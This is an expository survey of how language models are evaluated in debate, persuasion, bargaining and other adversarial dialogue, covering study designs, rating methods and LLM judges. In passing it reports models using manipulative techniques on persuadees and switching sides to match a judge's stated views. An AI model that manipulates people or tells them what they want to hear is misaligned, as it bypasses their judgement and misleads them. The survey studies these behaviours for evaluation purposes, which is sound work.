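# Evaluating Language Models in Adversarial, Persuasive and Competitive Dialogue

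## What is tested, and what counts as winning

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. In most tests of language models, the model answers a question and someone marks the answer. Evaluations of adversarial, persuasive and competitive dialogue instead put the model in a conversation with another party, who may disagree with it, resist it or try to beat it, and record the outcome. Regulators as well as researchers now want the results. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

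Such conversations draw on three abilities. Opponent modelling means inferring what an opponent believes, wants or will do next, and using that to choose one's own move. Responding to an audience means noticing how listeners react and adjusting what one says. Sustaining an exchange means staying consistent and finding new things to say over many turns while the other side pushes back. A debater can have one of these abilities without the others, and many people who read an opponent well still bore their audience.

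A single fluent answer doesn't show whether a model can respond to an opponent, adapt to a listener or stay consistent across turns. A model asked for a speech in favour of a carbon tax may deal with stock objections, but it has no opponent whose objections it must answer. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a debater can do in a turn: propose a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack the opponent's claim, or rebut the opponent's attack. The last two require an opponent. Some faults, such as recycling arguments, appear only over several turns. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) measures this repetition in debates of eight turns. For the same reason, *R-Debater* (2025), which describes a debating system of that name, reports separate scores for single turns and whole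 debates.

Text that only looks like an exchange can also mislead an evaluator. In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues*, Mibayashi, Urakawa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini write Japanese rap battles on debating topics such as ambulance fees. The model wrote all four verses, two for each rapper, from a single prompt. Six students watched the battles and rated them 4.66 out of 5 for whether the speakers responded to each other, the highest of the four ratings for quality as rap. But the same model had written every line that each rapper answered. The researchers wanted a teaching tool, and this is no flaw in one, but it makes the result very weak evidence about a contest.

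### The kinds of dialogue

Researchers have borrowed most of their tests from contests people already hold. These contests differ in who takes part and whom a speaker has to persuade.

| Dialogue | Parties | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Formal debate | Two debaters or teams, each the other's opponent, before a judge or an audience | A verdict, or a vote before and after |
| One-to-one persuasion | A persuader and a persuadee | Attitude change, or an action |
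| Bargaining | Two or more negotiators with partly opposed interests | What the deal is worth to each |
| Hidden-role game | Players who secretly belong to opposing sides | Which side wins under the rules |
| Performance | A performer and an audience, with a rival performer in a battle | Laughter, ratings or votes |

In a formal debate, one side supports a statement, called the motion, and the other opposes it. Wang and colleagues use a simplified Oxford format in which each side has four minutes to open, four for rebuttal and two to close. The debaters speak to each other, but they are trying to persuade a third party, and nobody expects the opponent to give way. The instructions to debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) make winning the primary objective and forbid conceding, however the argument goes. A test with this rule measures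 advocacy, but it cannot show whether the model would recognise a good counterargument, because the model is not allowed to act on one.

In one-to-one persuasion, the person being persuaded is both opponent and audience, and has not been told to resist. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or AI persuader. The typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

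In bargaining, both parties have a reason to agree but want different terms. A seller knows the lowest price she would take but has to guess the buyer's highest, so opponent modelling matters from the first offer. In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, the werewolves know one another, while each villager knows only their own role. Everyone argues about who is who before voting somebody out, so each player has to persuade the others and judge what they say.

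Performance depends most heavily on the audience. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson, 2025) argues that researchers should judge AI comedy live, in front of people who came to enjoy themselves, because timing and the audience's reaction are part of the skill. One of its examples is from 2010, when the roboticist Heather Knight put a small robot on stage to tell jokes written by people. Cameras tracked how the audience reacted to each line, and the robot used those reactions to choose its next joke. By contrast, the prompt for the AI comedian in *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) calls for longer pauses after a punchline to leave room for laughter. A model can follow that instruction without an audience, so a well-placed pause does not show that the model is responding to anyone.

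Battles add an opponent, so the order of speaking can matter. In the Royal Literary Fund's *Losing the freestyle battle, winning the lyrical war*, a rapper recalls always choosing to go second when he won the toss, because it gave him more time to think and more of the other rapper's material to turn against him. An evaluator who always lets the same model go second gives it that advantage.

### The kinds of outcome

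The most familiar outcome is a judge's verdict. The judge may be an expert, a crowd of paid annotators or a language model (an LLM judge). Verdicts are attractive because almost any conversation can be judged. But no rule settles who has won a debate, as Wang and colleagues observe, so a verdict is the judge's opinion of the performance, and the judge may actually agree with the losing side.

Attitude change is the shift in a persuadee's stated agreement from before the conversation to after it. This shift must be compared with a baseline, usually an active control, a group that has a similar conversation with no persuasive aim. Viewers of the rap battles changed their stance in 63 of 120 cases after about a minute and a half of rapping, but Mibayashi and colleagues had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of those stances would have changed anyway.

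When a test measures persuasion by an action, the persuadee has to give something up. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

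*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions to test whether attitude change predicts action. The AI persuaders raised both support for the petitions and the number of signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, however, the effect on support was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). In a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies, giving people information about the issue ranked among the best for changing attitudes but last for gaining signatures. With so few combinations and strategies, the experiments could have missed a modest link. Even so, evaluators interested in behaviour should measure it directly, although attitudes are much easier to measure.

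A game payoff is the closest thing to an objective score. In Werewolf, the villagers win when they have eliminated every werewolf and the werewolves win when they have killed every villager, so no one has to judge the speeches. But a payoff also depends on who else was playing, which is why Dementaviciute and colleagues left game tournaments out of their comparison of persuasion tests.

Finally, a model can succeed under formal rules of argument, which track each side's commitments and under which a side loses if it concedes the point or withdraws its claim. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ranked 13 students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, once by such rules and once by crowd preference. The crowd ranked all nine systems above every student. Under the formal rules, a student whom the crowd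 had ranked fifteenth came first, and the crowd's favourite system came thirteenth. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each system decided for itself whether it had lost, which gave an advantage to any that rarely conceded. Even so, the result suggests that arguing well and sounding persuasive should be measured separately.

None of these outcomes shows which ability produced it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute much of the AI's advantage in changing attitudes to how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when they limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the best human debaters. An AI that persuades this way may win without working out anything about the person it is talking to. Tests of the separate abilities therefore have to examine the conversation as well as its result.

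### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Outcomes also don't show how the persuader achieved them. Dementaviciute and colleagues use "persuasion" for any intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. They distinguish rational persuasion, which openly engages a person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for example by deception. A fundraiser might get the same £10 donation by explaining what the money will buy, which is rational persuasion, or by inventing a midnight deadline, which is manipulation.

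In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that manipulation wrongs a person whatever its result, because it bypasses their judgement. Its outcome is also harmful if it works and the new belief or choice is bad for them. In experiments with 10,101 people, the researchers therefore measured both how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques and how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved. The frequency of the techniques did not consistently predict success, so neither measurement can replace the other.

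Not every evaluation distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift of opinion as "successful persuasion and manipulation", and reports success rates between 82% and 99% for six models. By this measure, a model that changed minds with sound evidence would score the same as one that did so by lying. Asking the people being persuaded does not help much either. In the conversations that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

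Model rankings also depend on which test of persuasion is used. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, using other language models as the persuadee wherever a test needed one. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Rankings were moderately similar across the tests of rational persuasion, but the tests of manipulation produced rankings that matched neither those nor one another. This is partly because some models refuse to manipulate, and refusals scored zero. A low score can therefore mean either that a model is unable to persuade or that it declined to try, a difference that matters to safety evaluators.

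### One audience, two winners

Even when the kind of dialogue and the audience are fixed, the scoring rule can decide the winner. Suppose 100 people vote on a motion before a debate and again after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Against | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Undecided | 20 | 4 | −16 |

The "for" side wins by 12 to 4 if votes gained decide the winner, but the "against" side wins by 54 to 42 if the final vote does. Both rules are reasonable. The final vote is the right measure of whether the motion would pass, but a poor measure of debating skill, because the "against" side began 20 votes ahead and could have won by doing very little.

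The totals also don't show who changed their vote. Perhaps no one switched sides, and the 16 undecided people who made up their minds split 12 to 4 in favor of the motion. But the totals would be the same if ten opponents switched to the "for" side and those 16 split 14 to 2 against the motion. In that case, the "for" side was very good at converting opponents but very bad at persuading the undecided. Only ballots that link each person's two votes can distinguish these cases, and an evaluator has to arrange for them before the debate.

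Evaluators also need to set the rule for picking a winner at the same point, and decide how to treat people who vote only once. An evaluator who makes these choices after counting the votes can make either side win and give a plausible reason for it.

### Project Debater

This has happened with a real audience, in work that predates today's models. IBM began building Project Debater in 2012. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how its separate components searched about 400 million newspaper articles for arguments and arranged them into speeches. In 2018 it won one debate against a human and almost tied another, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. In February 2019 it argued in San Francisco for subsidising preschools, against the champion debater Harish Natarajan. Support for the subsidies fell from 79% before the debate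 to 62% afterwards, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%, according to the Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). The organisers had decided to judge the debate by the shift in votes, so Natarajan won, although the machine's side still had about twice as many votes. Slonim and colleagues note that the starting vote left only 21% of the audience for the machine to convince, compared with 87% for Natarajan. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world-class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) called the result a draw, apparently because it read a single swing of 17 points as 17 for each side. It also reports that over half the audience said the machine had enriched their knowledge, while about a fifth said the same of Natarajan. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Noam Slonim, who led the project, recalls the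 machine winning on that question in almost all its debates. In November 2019 it appeared at the Cambridge Union, where it gave the opening case for both sides and human teams argued the rest. *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate* (Kahn, 2019) reports that the audience voted 52.1% against the motion, but this result can't count for or against the machine because it had spoken for both sides.

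## Running a debate contest between models or against people

One debate is weak evidence of a debater's skill, because the motion, the side or the order of speaking may have decided it. A contest has many debates, arranged so that these influences cancel out. The organiser writes the motions, sets the turns and their length, assigns the sides and swaps them, collects verdicts and converts them into ratings, and reports the debates that failed.

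In the LLM Debate Benchmark, run by Lech Mazur, two language models debate a motion over ten turns, from opening to closing statements, with pressure questions in between. They then swap sides and debate the same motion again. The ratings in the June 2026 snapshot are based on 1,569 of these side-swapped pairings, or 3,138 debates.

### Motions, turns and speaking order

A good motion is one that a competent debater could win from either side. Such motions are hard to find. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked four models for their own view of each one, several times and in different wordings, and dropped every question on which any model contradicted itself, which left 145. One is whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty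 defendant go, and another is whether a personal trainer should lie about his certificates. Even a skilled debater would probably struggle to defend taking the bribe. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates, picked the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which debater argued for it (the lowest possible figure is 50%). The filter probably made the questions more one-sided, since a question that four models each answer consistently is likely to have an obvious answer.

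An organiser can find motions that favour one side with little effort by having a model debate itself a dozen times on each draft motion. If one side wins nearly every time, the motion needs rewording or replacing.

More turns give debaters more room to respond, but they cost more to run and judge. Three turns each, as in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, allow a reply and a reply to the reply. With ten, a debater may run out of material, which may be what the evaluator wants to see. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) set a minimum of two rounds and let the judge call for more, up to five, if it could not decide. A flexible length needs a rule for debates that never produce a winner, and theirs gave the win to the side defending the official answer.

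Each turn needs a firm word limit, because LLM judges tend to favour longer arguments. A model may exceed a 200-word limit set in the prompt, so the organiser has to count the words and have the model rewrite any turn that runs over.

Speaking order also matters. In a sequential debate, the second speaker can respond to the first speaker's argument and has the last word. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write at once, having seen only the earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues ran both kinds with OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each match-up had 290 sequential debates, so if order had no effect, the second speaker would win about 145, and would win 162 or more only about one time in forty. In five of the six match-ups, the second speaker won far more debates than chance would produce. o3 ranked first in both formats, but Gemini 2.0 Flash came last in simultaneous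 debates and GPT-4o came last in sequential ones. An organiser who prefers sequential debates should therefore have each model speak first in half of them.

### Why the sides have to be swapped

Few motions are perfectly even, and an uneven one can reverse a result. Suppose debater A would win 64 of 100 debates against debater B on an even motion, but they debate a motion on which the "for" side wins 80 of 100 debates between equally skilled debaters. If skill and side combine as in the standard rating formula, described later in this section, the expected results are as follows:

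| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A for, B against | 88 | 12 |
| A against, B for | 31 | 69 |
| Both together | 119 | 81 |

An organiser who ran only the debates in the second row would report that B was a much better debater than A, but A does better when the sides are swapped.

Even with the swap, uneven motions make debaters look closer in ability than they are. A wins 59.5% of the 200 debates, not 64%, because the motion decides many debates that skill would otherwise have decided.

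Scoring by pairs avoids this problem. In 1,000 swapped pairs on this motion, A would win both debates about 270 times and B would win both about 85 times, assuming that the first result has no influence on the second. The other 645 pairs would end with one win each. The ratio of 270 to 85 is about 3.2, and its square root is about 1.78, which is the ratio of 64 to 36. The motion's effect cancels out because it helps each debater once. But nearly two thirds of the pairs contribute nothing to this estimate, so an uneven motion wastes most of the money spent on it even when the organiser scores by pairs.

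The organiser also has to assign the sides. In their sequential debates, Carro and colleagues let the opening model choose which side to defend, then repeated the debate with the other model opening and choosing. Whenever the two models preferred opposite sides, each argued the same side both times, and only the speaking order changed.

### Arguing for what the model already believes

A side swap makes every model argue for some positions it would not choose, which may be a handicap. Carro and colleagues treated the answer that a model gave consistently as its belief, and then rated each model separately on debates where it argued for its belief and debates where it argued against it. All four models did better when arguing for what they believed, though the size of the gap varied. A single average would have hidden why Claude Sonnet 4 fell behind o3 in sequential debates. It was about as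 strong as o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but it did so much worse when arguing against them that it fell behind overall.

A second test gave the opposite result. The researchers asked GPT-5-chat to judge which was better between arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate accounts, as it does in people, though they doubt how far this comparison applies to language models.

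Both results could also arise because the side that matches the models' beliefs is easier to defend. The models mostly gave priority to the same moral norms, such as not breaking the law, and the judge was a language model that may well have shared them. If both debaters and the judge think the bribe is wrong, whoever defends it has to work harder, and writes a more careful argument but still loses. Swapping the debaters can't separate the effect of belief from that of ease, because both models believe in the same side. Only motions on which the two models disagree could do that, ideally with a judge whose own leaning was known, and the researchers had not measured this judge's leaning. So models seem to argue more successfully for the side they favour, but it is not clear that believing in it is the reason.

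The same study gives another reason not to let models pick their sides. When the prompt described a judge whose views opposed the model's own, the models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without that description. If models could choose their sides, the contest would partly measure how willing they are to tell the judge what the judge wants to hear.

### Debates built from exam questions

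Cao and Zhao used exam questions instead of contested motions. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and removed the wrong options. One model is given the official answer and defends it. The other is told that this answer is wrong and has to propose and defend a different one. The judge, GPT-4o, sees the question and the debate but isn't told which answer is correct. The roles are very unequal by design because the official answer is usually right, so every pair of models debated each question twice, swapping roles. The eleven models produced 5,500 debates.

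The debate ranking largely followed exam scores. DeepSeek V3, which answered 74% of the questions correctly, came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 80%, came second. Mistral 7B was last on both measures. Mixtral 8×7B moved the most, from tenth in the exam to seventh in debate. GPT-4o both judged and competed, which is bad practice, but it does not seem to have favoured itself much, since it came third in the exam and fifth in debate. The result of a second tournament, on 448 graduate-level science questions, is harder to trust because Llama 4 Scout was the judge and also won, taking between 78% and 87% of its debates against each opponent.

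This was meant to address contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the exam and the model reproduces memorized answers. Cao and Zhao deliberately contaminated Llama 3.1 8B by training it on the 50 test questions.

| | Original Llama 3.1 8B | After training on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions answered correctly | 50% | 82% |
| Debates won against the original | 50% by definition | 46% |
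| Debates won against DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 16% |
| … when defending the official answer | 22% | 26% |
| … when challenging it | 12% | 6% |

The samples are too small to support Cao and Zhao's conclusion that the training made the model a worse debater. Each overall figure comes from 100 debates, so 46% is well within chance variation of 50%, and the fall from 17% to 16% is a difference of one debate. The table does show that a gain of 32 points on the exam brought no visible gain in debating, which is the useful result for an evaluator worried about contamination.

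The reason for this result is less clear. Cao and Zhao interpret it as memorisation without understanding, but the design also removes most of the benefit of memorising answers. A model defending the official answer receives it in the prompt, so remembering it is no advantage, and remembering it would hinder a model that has to argue against it. The format therefore resists leaked answers whether or not it measures understanding, but it would not protect against a model trained on good arguments about the same questions.

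### From verdicts to ratings

The wording of the question put to the judge determines what a verdict means. Carro and colleagues asked their judge to decide both which debater was more convincing and which stance was right, but recorded only its answer about the stance. The judge could follow its own opinion and still comply with the instructions, which may partly explain why it gave the same answer so often. Cao and Zhao told their judge that it need not find the correct answer and should only decide who had made the stronger case. That instruction doesn't remove a judge's opinions, but it does direct the judge to assess the debating.

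If every model meets every other equally often, counting wins is enough to rank them. Most contests are untidier. New models join, some pairings never take place, and one model may have faced mostly weak opponents. The usual remedy is a Bradley-Terry rating, which takes into account whom each debater has beaten. It gives every debater a positive strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

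P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A debater with three times its opponent's strength should win three debates in four. Strengths can run over a very wide range, so organisers usually convert them to the scale of the Elo system used in chess, where the rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. In terms of the ratings *R*, the same formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

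Two of the ratings in the June 2026 snapshot of the LLM Debate Benchmark are 1767.8 and 1606.9, a gap of 160.9 points. If the ratings are read on the 400-point scale, the higher-rated model should win about 72% of debates between the two, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−160.9/400)) ≈ 0.716. A gap of 100 points would mean 64%, and a gap of 400 points 91%.

A computer finds the strengths by repeated adjustment. *RankJudge* (2026), which describes a tool for testing LLM judges, sets out a standard method. Every debater starts with the same strength. To update a debater's strength, the program takes each opponent, divides the number of debates between the two by the sum of their current strengths, and adds up the results. The new strength is the debater's number of wins divided by this total. Suppose A has beaten B in 72 of 100 debates and both start at 1. The total for each is 100 divided by 2, or 50, so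 A's new strength is 72 divided by 50, or 1.44, and B's is 28 divided by 50, or 0.56. The ratio of their strengths already matches the ratio of their wins, so with two debaters one round is enough. With more debaters, the program repeats the step until the strengths settle. The formula then predicts exactly as many wins for each debater as it had.

A tie normally counts as half a win for each side, as in *The Token Games* (2026), a contest in which models set each other puzzles. How ties are handled seems to matter little when there are many results. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) rated models on about 1.8 million comparisons by human voters, with and without ties, and the two sets of ratings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.999).

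The constant is arbitrary. *The Token Games* gives 1000 points to whichever model comes first in the alphabet, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* gives 1000 to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) builds its scale around 1500. Carro and colleagues centre their scale on zero, so their winner, o3, is rated only 110.7. That rating can't be compared with 1767.8, because only the gaps between ratings within one contest are meaningful.

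### What a rating can hide

A rating compresses all of a debater's results into one number, sometimes losing very little information. In the simultaneous debates that Carro and colleagues ran, the ratings come close to reproducing the result of every match-up.

| Match-up (share won by the first model) | Implied by the ratings | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 61% |
| o3 against GPT-4o | 70% | 69% |
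| o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o | 57% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 56% |

Ratings can fail to predict the results of particular match-ups. Among three debaters, A might beat B in 70% of their debates, B might beat C in 70%, and C might beat A in 70%, perhaps because each has a style that troubles one of the others. All three would win half of their debates overall and get the same rating, so the formula would wrongly predict an even contest for every pair.

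Now suppose two more models join the contest, both debating exactly like B. A beats each of the three B-type models 70% of the time and still usually loses to C, so its overall win rate rises to 60%. The B-type models stay at 50%, and C falls to 40%. A now ranks first and C last, although no debater has changed and C still beats A 70% of the time. This is a risk in contests between language models, because one company may enter several versions of the same model.

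Both problems depend on such loops, and Cao and Zhao found very few. Their main tournament of 55 pairs had one marginal case, and they found a few more when they looked at only the defending or only the challenging role. They propose placing a new model by a kind of binary search, in which a model that beats one reference model and loses to a stronger one is ranked between them. That would save a lot of money. But their models scored from 34% to 80% on the exam, and the stronger model in a pair usually won 70% to 90% of the debates. Loops are much more likely among models of nearly equal strength, which are the ones people most want to rank.

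When Cao and Zhao added the retrained Llama model to the pool, DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry score rose from 1963 to 1981. They call such shifts drastic and recommend another rating system, TrueSkill. But most of the shift was a change in the arbitrary constant that all the scores share, which fixing one model's score would have removed. All eleven models' scores rose, nearly all of them by 23 or 24 points, and DeepSeek V3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 82 points to 77.

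Their scores show why an organiser should state the scale. DeepSeek V3 is 948 points above Mistral 7B. On the 400-point scale, Mistral 7B would win fewer than one in 200 debates against it, but it won 10% of those in which it defended the official answer. Either the scores are on a different scale or the formula fits badly at the extremes.

Each rating also needs a margin of error. If one model wins 60 of 100 debates against another, the best estimate of the rating gap is 70 points, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 144 points. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), which rated models and people in Chinese-language debates, gives an optimistic estimate that a newcomer's ranking becomes relatively stable after about 15 debates. In the same contest, the interval for the human debaters ran from 550 points below their rating to 64 above it with an automatic judge, and from 22 below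 to 50 above with professional judges. A motion that favors one side also affects every debate on it, so treating those debates as independent can give a misleading margin of error.

### Debates that fail

Some debates don't produce a usable result, and how the organiser handles them can change the ranking. A model may refuse to defend its side, write far too much or stop partway through, or the judge may reply with something that isn't a verdict.

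In the earlier example of debaters A and B, where the motion favoured the "for" side, suppose A refuses to argue in 50 of its 100 debates on the difficult side. If the organiser drops those 50, A has won about 69% of the remaining debates, compared with the 59.5% it would have won if it had argued every debate. If refusals count as losses, A has won 52%. Dropping both debates in any pair that includes a refusal gives about 60%, as long as the refused debates were otherwise like the rest. The right rule depends on the purpose of the contest. A company choosing a debating coach may want to count a refusal as a loss, while a researcher comparing skill may not. The organiser should set the rule beforehand and publish the number of refusals for each model, so that readers can recalculate the results.

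Failures by the judge are easier to miss. Cao and Zhao tried seven models as judges of a small tournament with four debaters. One judge, Mistral 7B, kept replying in the wrong format, and the software recorded each of these replies as a win for the side defending the official answer. Every debater defended in half of its debates, so the final totals were nearly equal, at 151, 150, 150 and 149 wins, as if the four debaters were equally good. The other six judges all ranked Mistral Large first and Mistral 7B last. Cao and Zhao noticed and reported the fault, but if Mistral 7B had been the only judge, they would have had no other results to compare with. Evaluators should record unreadable verdicts separately and never count them as a win for either side.

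### Debating against people

Debates against people are harder to arrange than debates between models. A model can debate the same motion twice with no memory of the first debate, but a person who has just argued for a motion knows the other side's best points after switching sides, so organisers usually have to balance sides across different people and motions. They also have to limit time and length. In the trial by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, such limits eliminated the AI's lead over the best debaters.

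*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of a model with human debaters. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, took part in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters read each debate without knowing who the debaters were, chose a winner and scored the performances from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2% of the time. That figure can't be a share of 100 debates, so it is presumably 256 of 500 verdicts. Even if every verdict were independent, the margin of error would be more than four points either way, so the result is best read as a draw between the model and the human debaters as a group.

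The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. This is a better result than a draw, but each person took part in only about five debates, so the order of the people is uncertain. The model also scored higher than the people mainly for presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, which raised its ranking but didn't win it many more debates. On most matters of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the case was, it was level with the people.

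Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, almost two years before the study appeared in May 2026, and the model is far behind the best models of late 2026. The study is good evidence that a model of that generation could already compete with experienced debaters over several turns, but it most likely underestimates what current models can do.

Belluzzo and colleagues also asked the raters for their position on the motion before and after each debate. The raters tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, and it made no difference whether that side was the model or the person. The debate may have changed their opinions, which then shaped their verdicts, or they may have picked a winner first and adjusted their opinions to match.

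## Choosing the judges and checking them

Every rating in a debate contest comes from verdicts, so an organiser has to choose who gives them and check how far to trust them. The organiser has five main choices.

| Judge | What tends to win | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd raters | Clear, confident, well-organised speech | Individuals disagree a lot, so each debate needs several |
| Experts | Answering the other side's points with good evidence | Scarce and expensive, and they disagree too |
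| One LLM judge | Structure and polish, and often length | Very cheap, but one bias affects every verdict |
| A panel of LLM judges | Whatever most of its members favour | Costs a few times more than one judge, and members often share errors |
| Formal rules of argument | Never giving up one's opening claim | Debaters must follow a protocol, and someone or something must interpret what they say |

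LLM judges cost far less than human ones. Robinson and colleagues paid their crowd raters an average of £11.49 an hour, so one person reading a 4,000-word debate at normal speed would cost about £3, and Belluzzo and colleagues used five raters for each debate. At the mid-2025 prices listed in *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026), GPT-4.1 could read a debate of the same length for about one US cent. Most large contests therefore use LLM judges, and most of the checks below are for them.

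### Agreement with people

An LLM judge usually stands in for people, so it should agree with them. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading because two judges will sometimes agree by chance, and more often when one side wins most of the debates. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

| | Even contest | One-sided contest |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 | 70 |
| Both pick B | 40 | 10 |
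| Person picks A, model picks B | 10 | 10 |
| Person picks B, model picks A | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.38 |

In the one-sided contest, each judge picks A 80 times. If they chose independently, they would both pick A in 64% of debates (0.8 × 0.8) and both pick B in 4%, which makes 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

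kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be low just because one verdict is very common, so it is sensible to report the percentage agreement as well, as *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) does.

A model judge's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with each other, which is often modest. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of experts rated conversations for skills such as resolving conflict. Even after several rounds of training, their kappas were between 0.45 and 0.64, and a model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

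A judge that passes this test on one kind of debate may fail it on another. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, people agreed with one another about 74% of the time. The automatic judge agreed with them 66% of the time when both debaters were models, but only 56% when the sample also included debates with human debaters. An organiser who plans to have models debate people should check the judge on that kind of debate.

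*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models as judges of 631 opening speeches, using ratings that the Project Debater team had collected. Expert debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems had written or assembled the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how good an opening it was.

The researchers took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person in each pair with a model and recalculated the agreement. They used a weighted kappa, which counts small differences in rating less than large ones. Several models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B did better. The researchers also compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human rating. Larger models generally did better, and those with fewer than 7 billion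 parameters did badly. But o3, the best debater in Carro and colleagues' contest, was a comparatively poor judge. Similarly, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that models that debated persuasively agreed with people's assessments of debates only about as often as expected by chance.

The strongest judges ranked the speeches in much the same order as people did, but scored the weak ones far lower. Qwen-2.5-72B and people both gave the human debaters about 4 out of 5. For speeches by a system built on GPT-2, a 2019 model, Qwen-2.5-72B gave about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. Such a judge can be good enough for ranking speeches even though it greatly exaggerates the gaps between them.

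The task was also easier than judging a contest between today's models, because telling an expert's speech from a GPT-2 system's is not very hard, whereas today's models all produce fluent speeches. Every speech in the study was an opening, so it cannot show whether a judge would notice that a debater had ignored a rebuttal. *DebateFlow*, a benchmark of four-turn debates, can be used to check this without relying on human verdicts. It plants a fault in one side, such as a dropped argument, and a competent judge should mark that side down.

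Sternlicht and colleagues also had five of the best judges rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five scored them above the human experts' speeches. People did not rate the new speeches, so the result reflects only the LLM judges' preferences. The human speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote neat paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. The researchers acknowledge that this polish may have raised its scores.

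### Agreement between judges

When human verdicts are too expensive, organisers often check whether several LLM judges agree. Miyaguchi and Johnston analysed how six leading models of mid-2025 scored 4,000 replies in simulated debates, and their results show why this is a poor substitute. The scores of the two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.84, and those of the two GPT models 0.77. Agreement between two judges from one family is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

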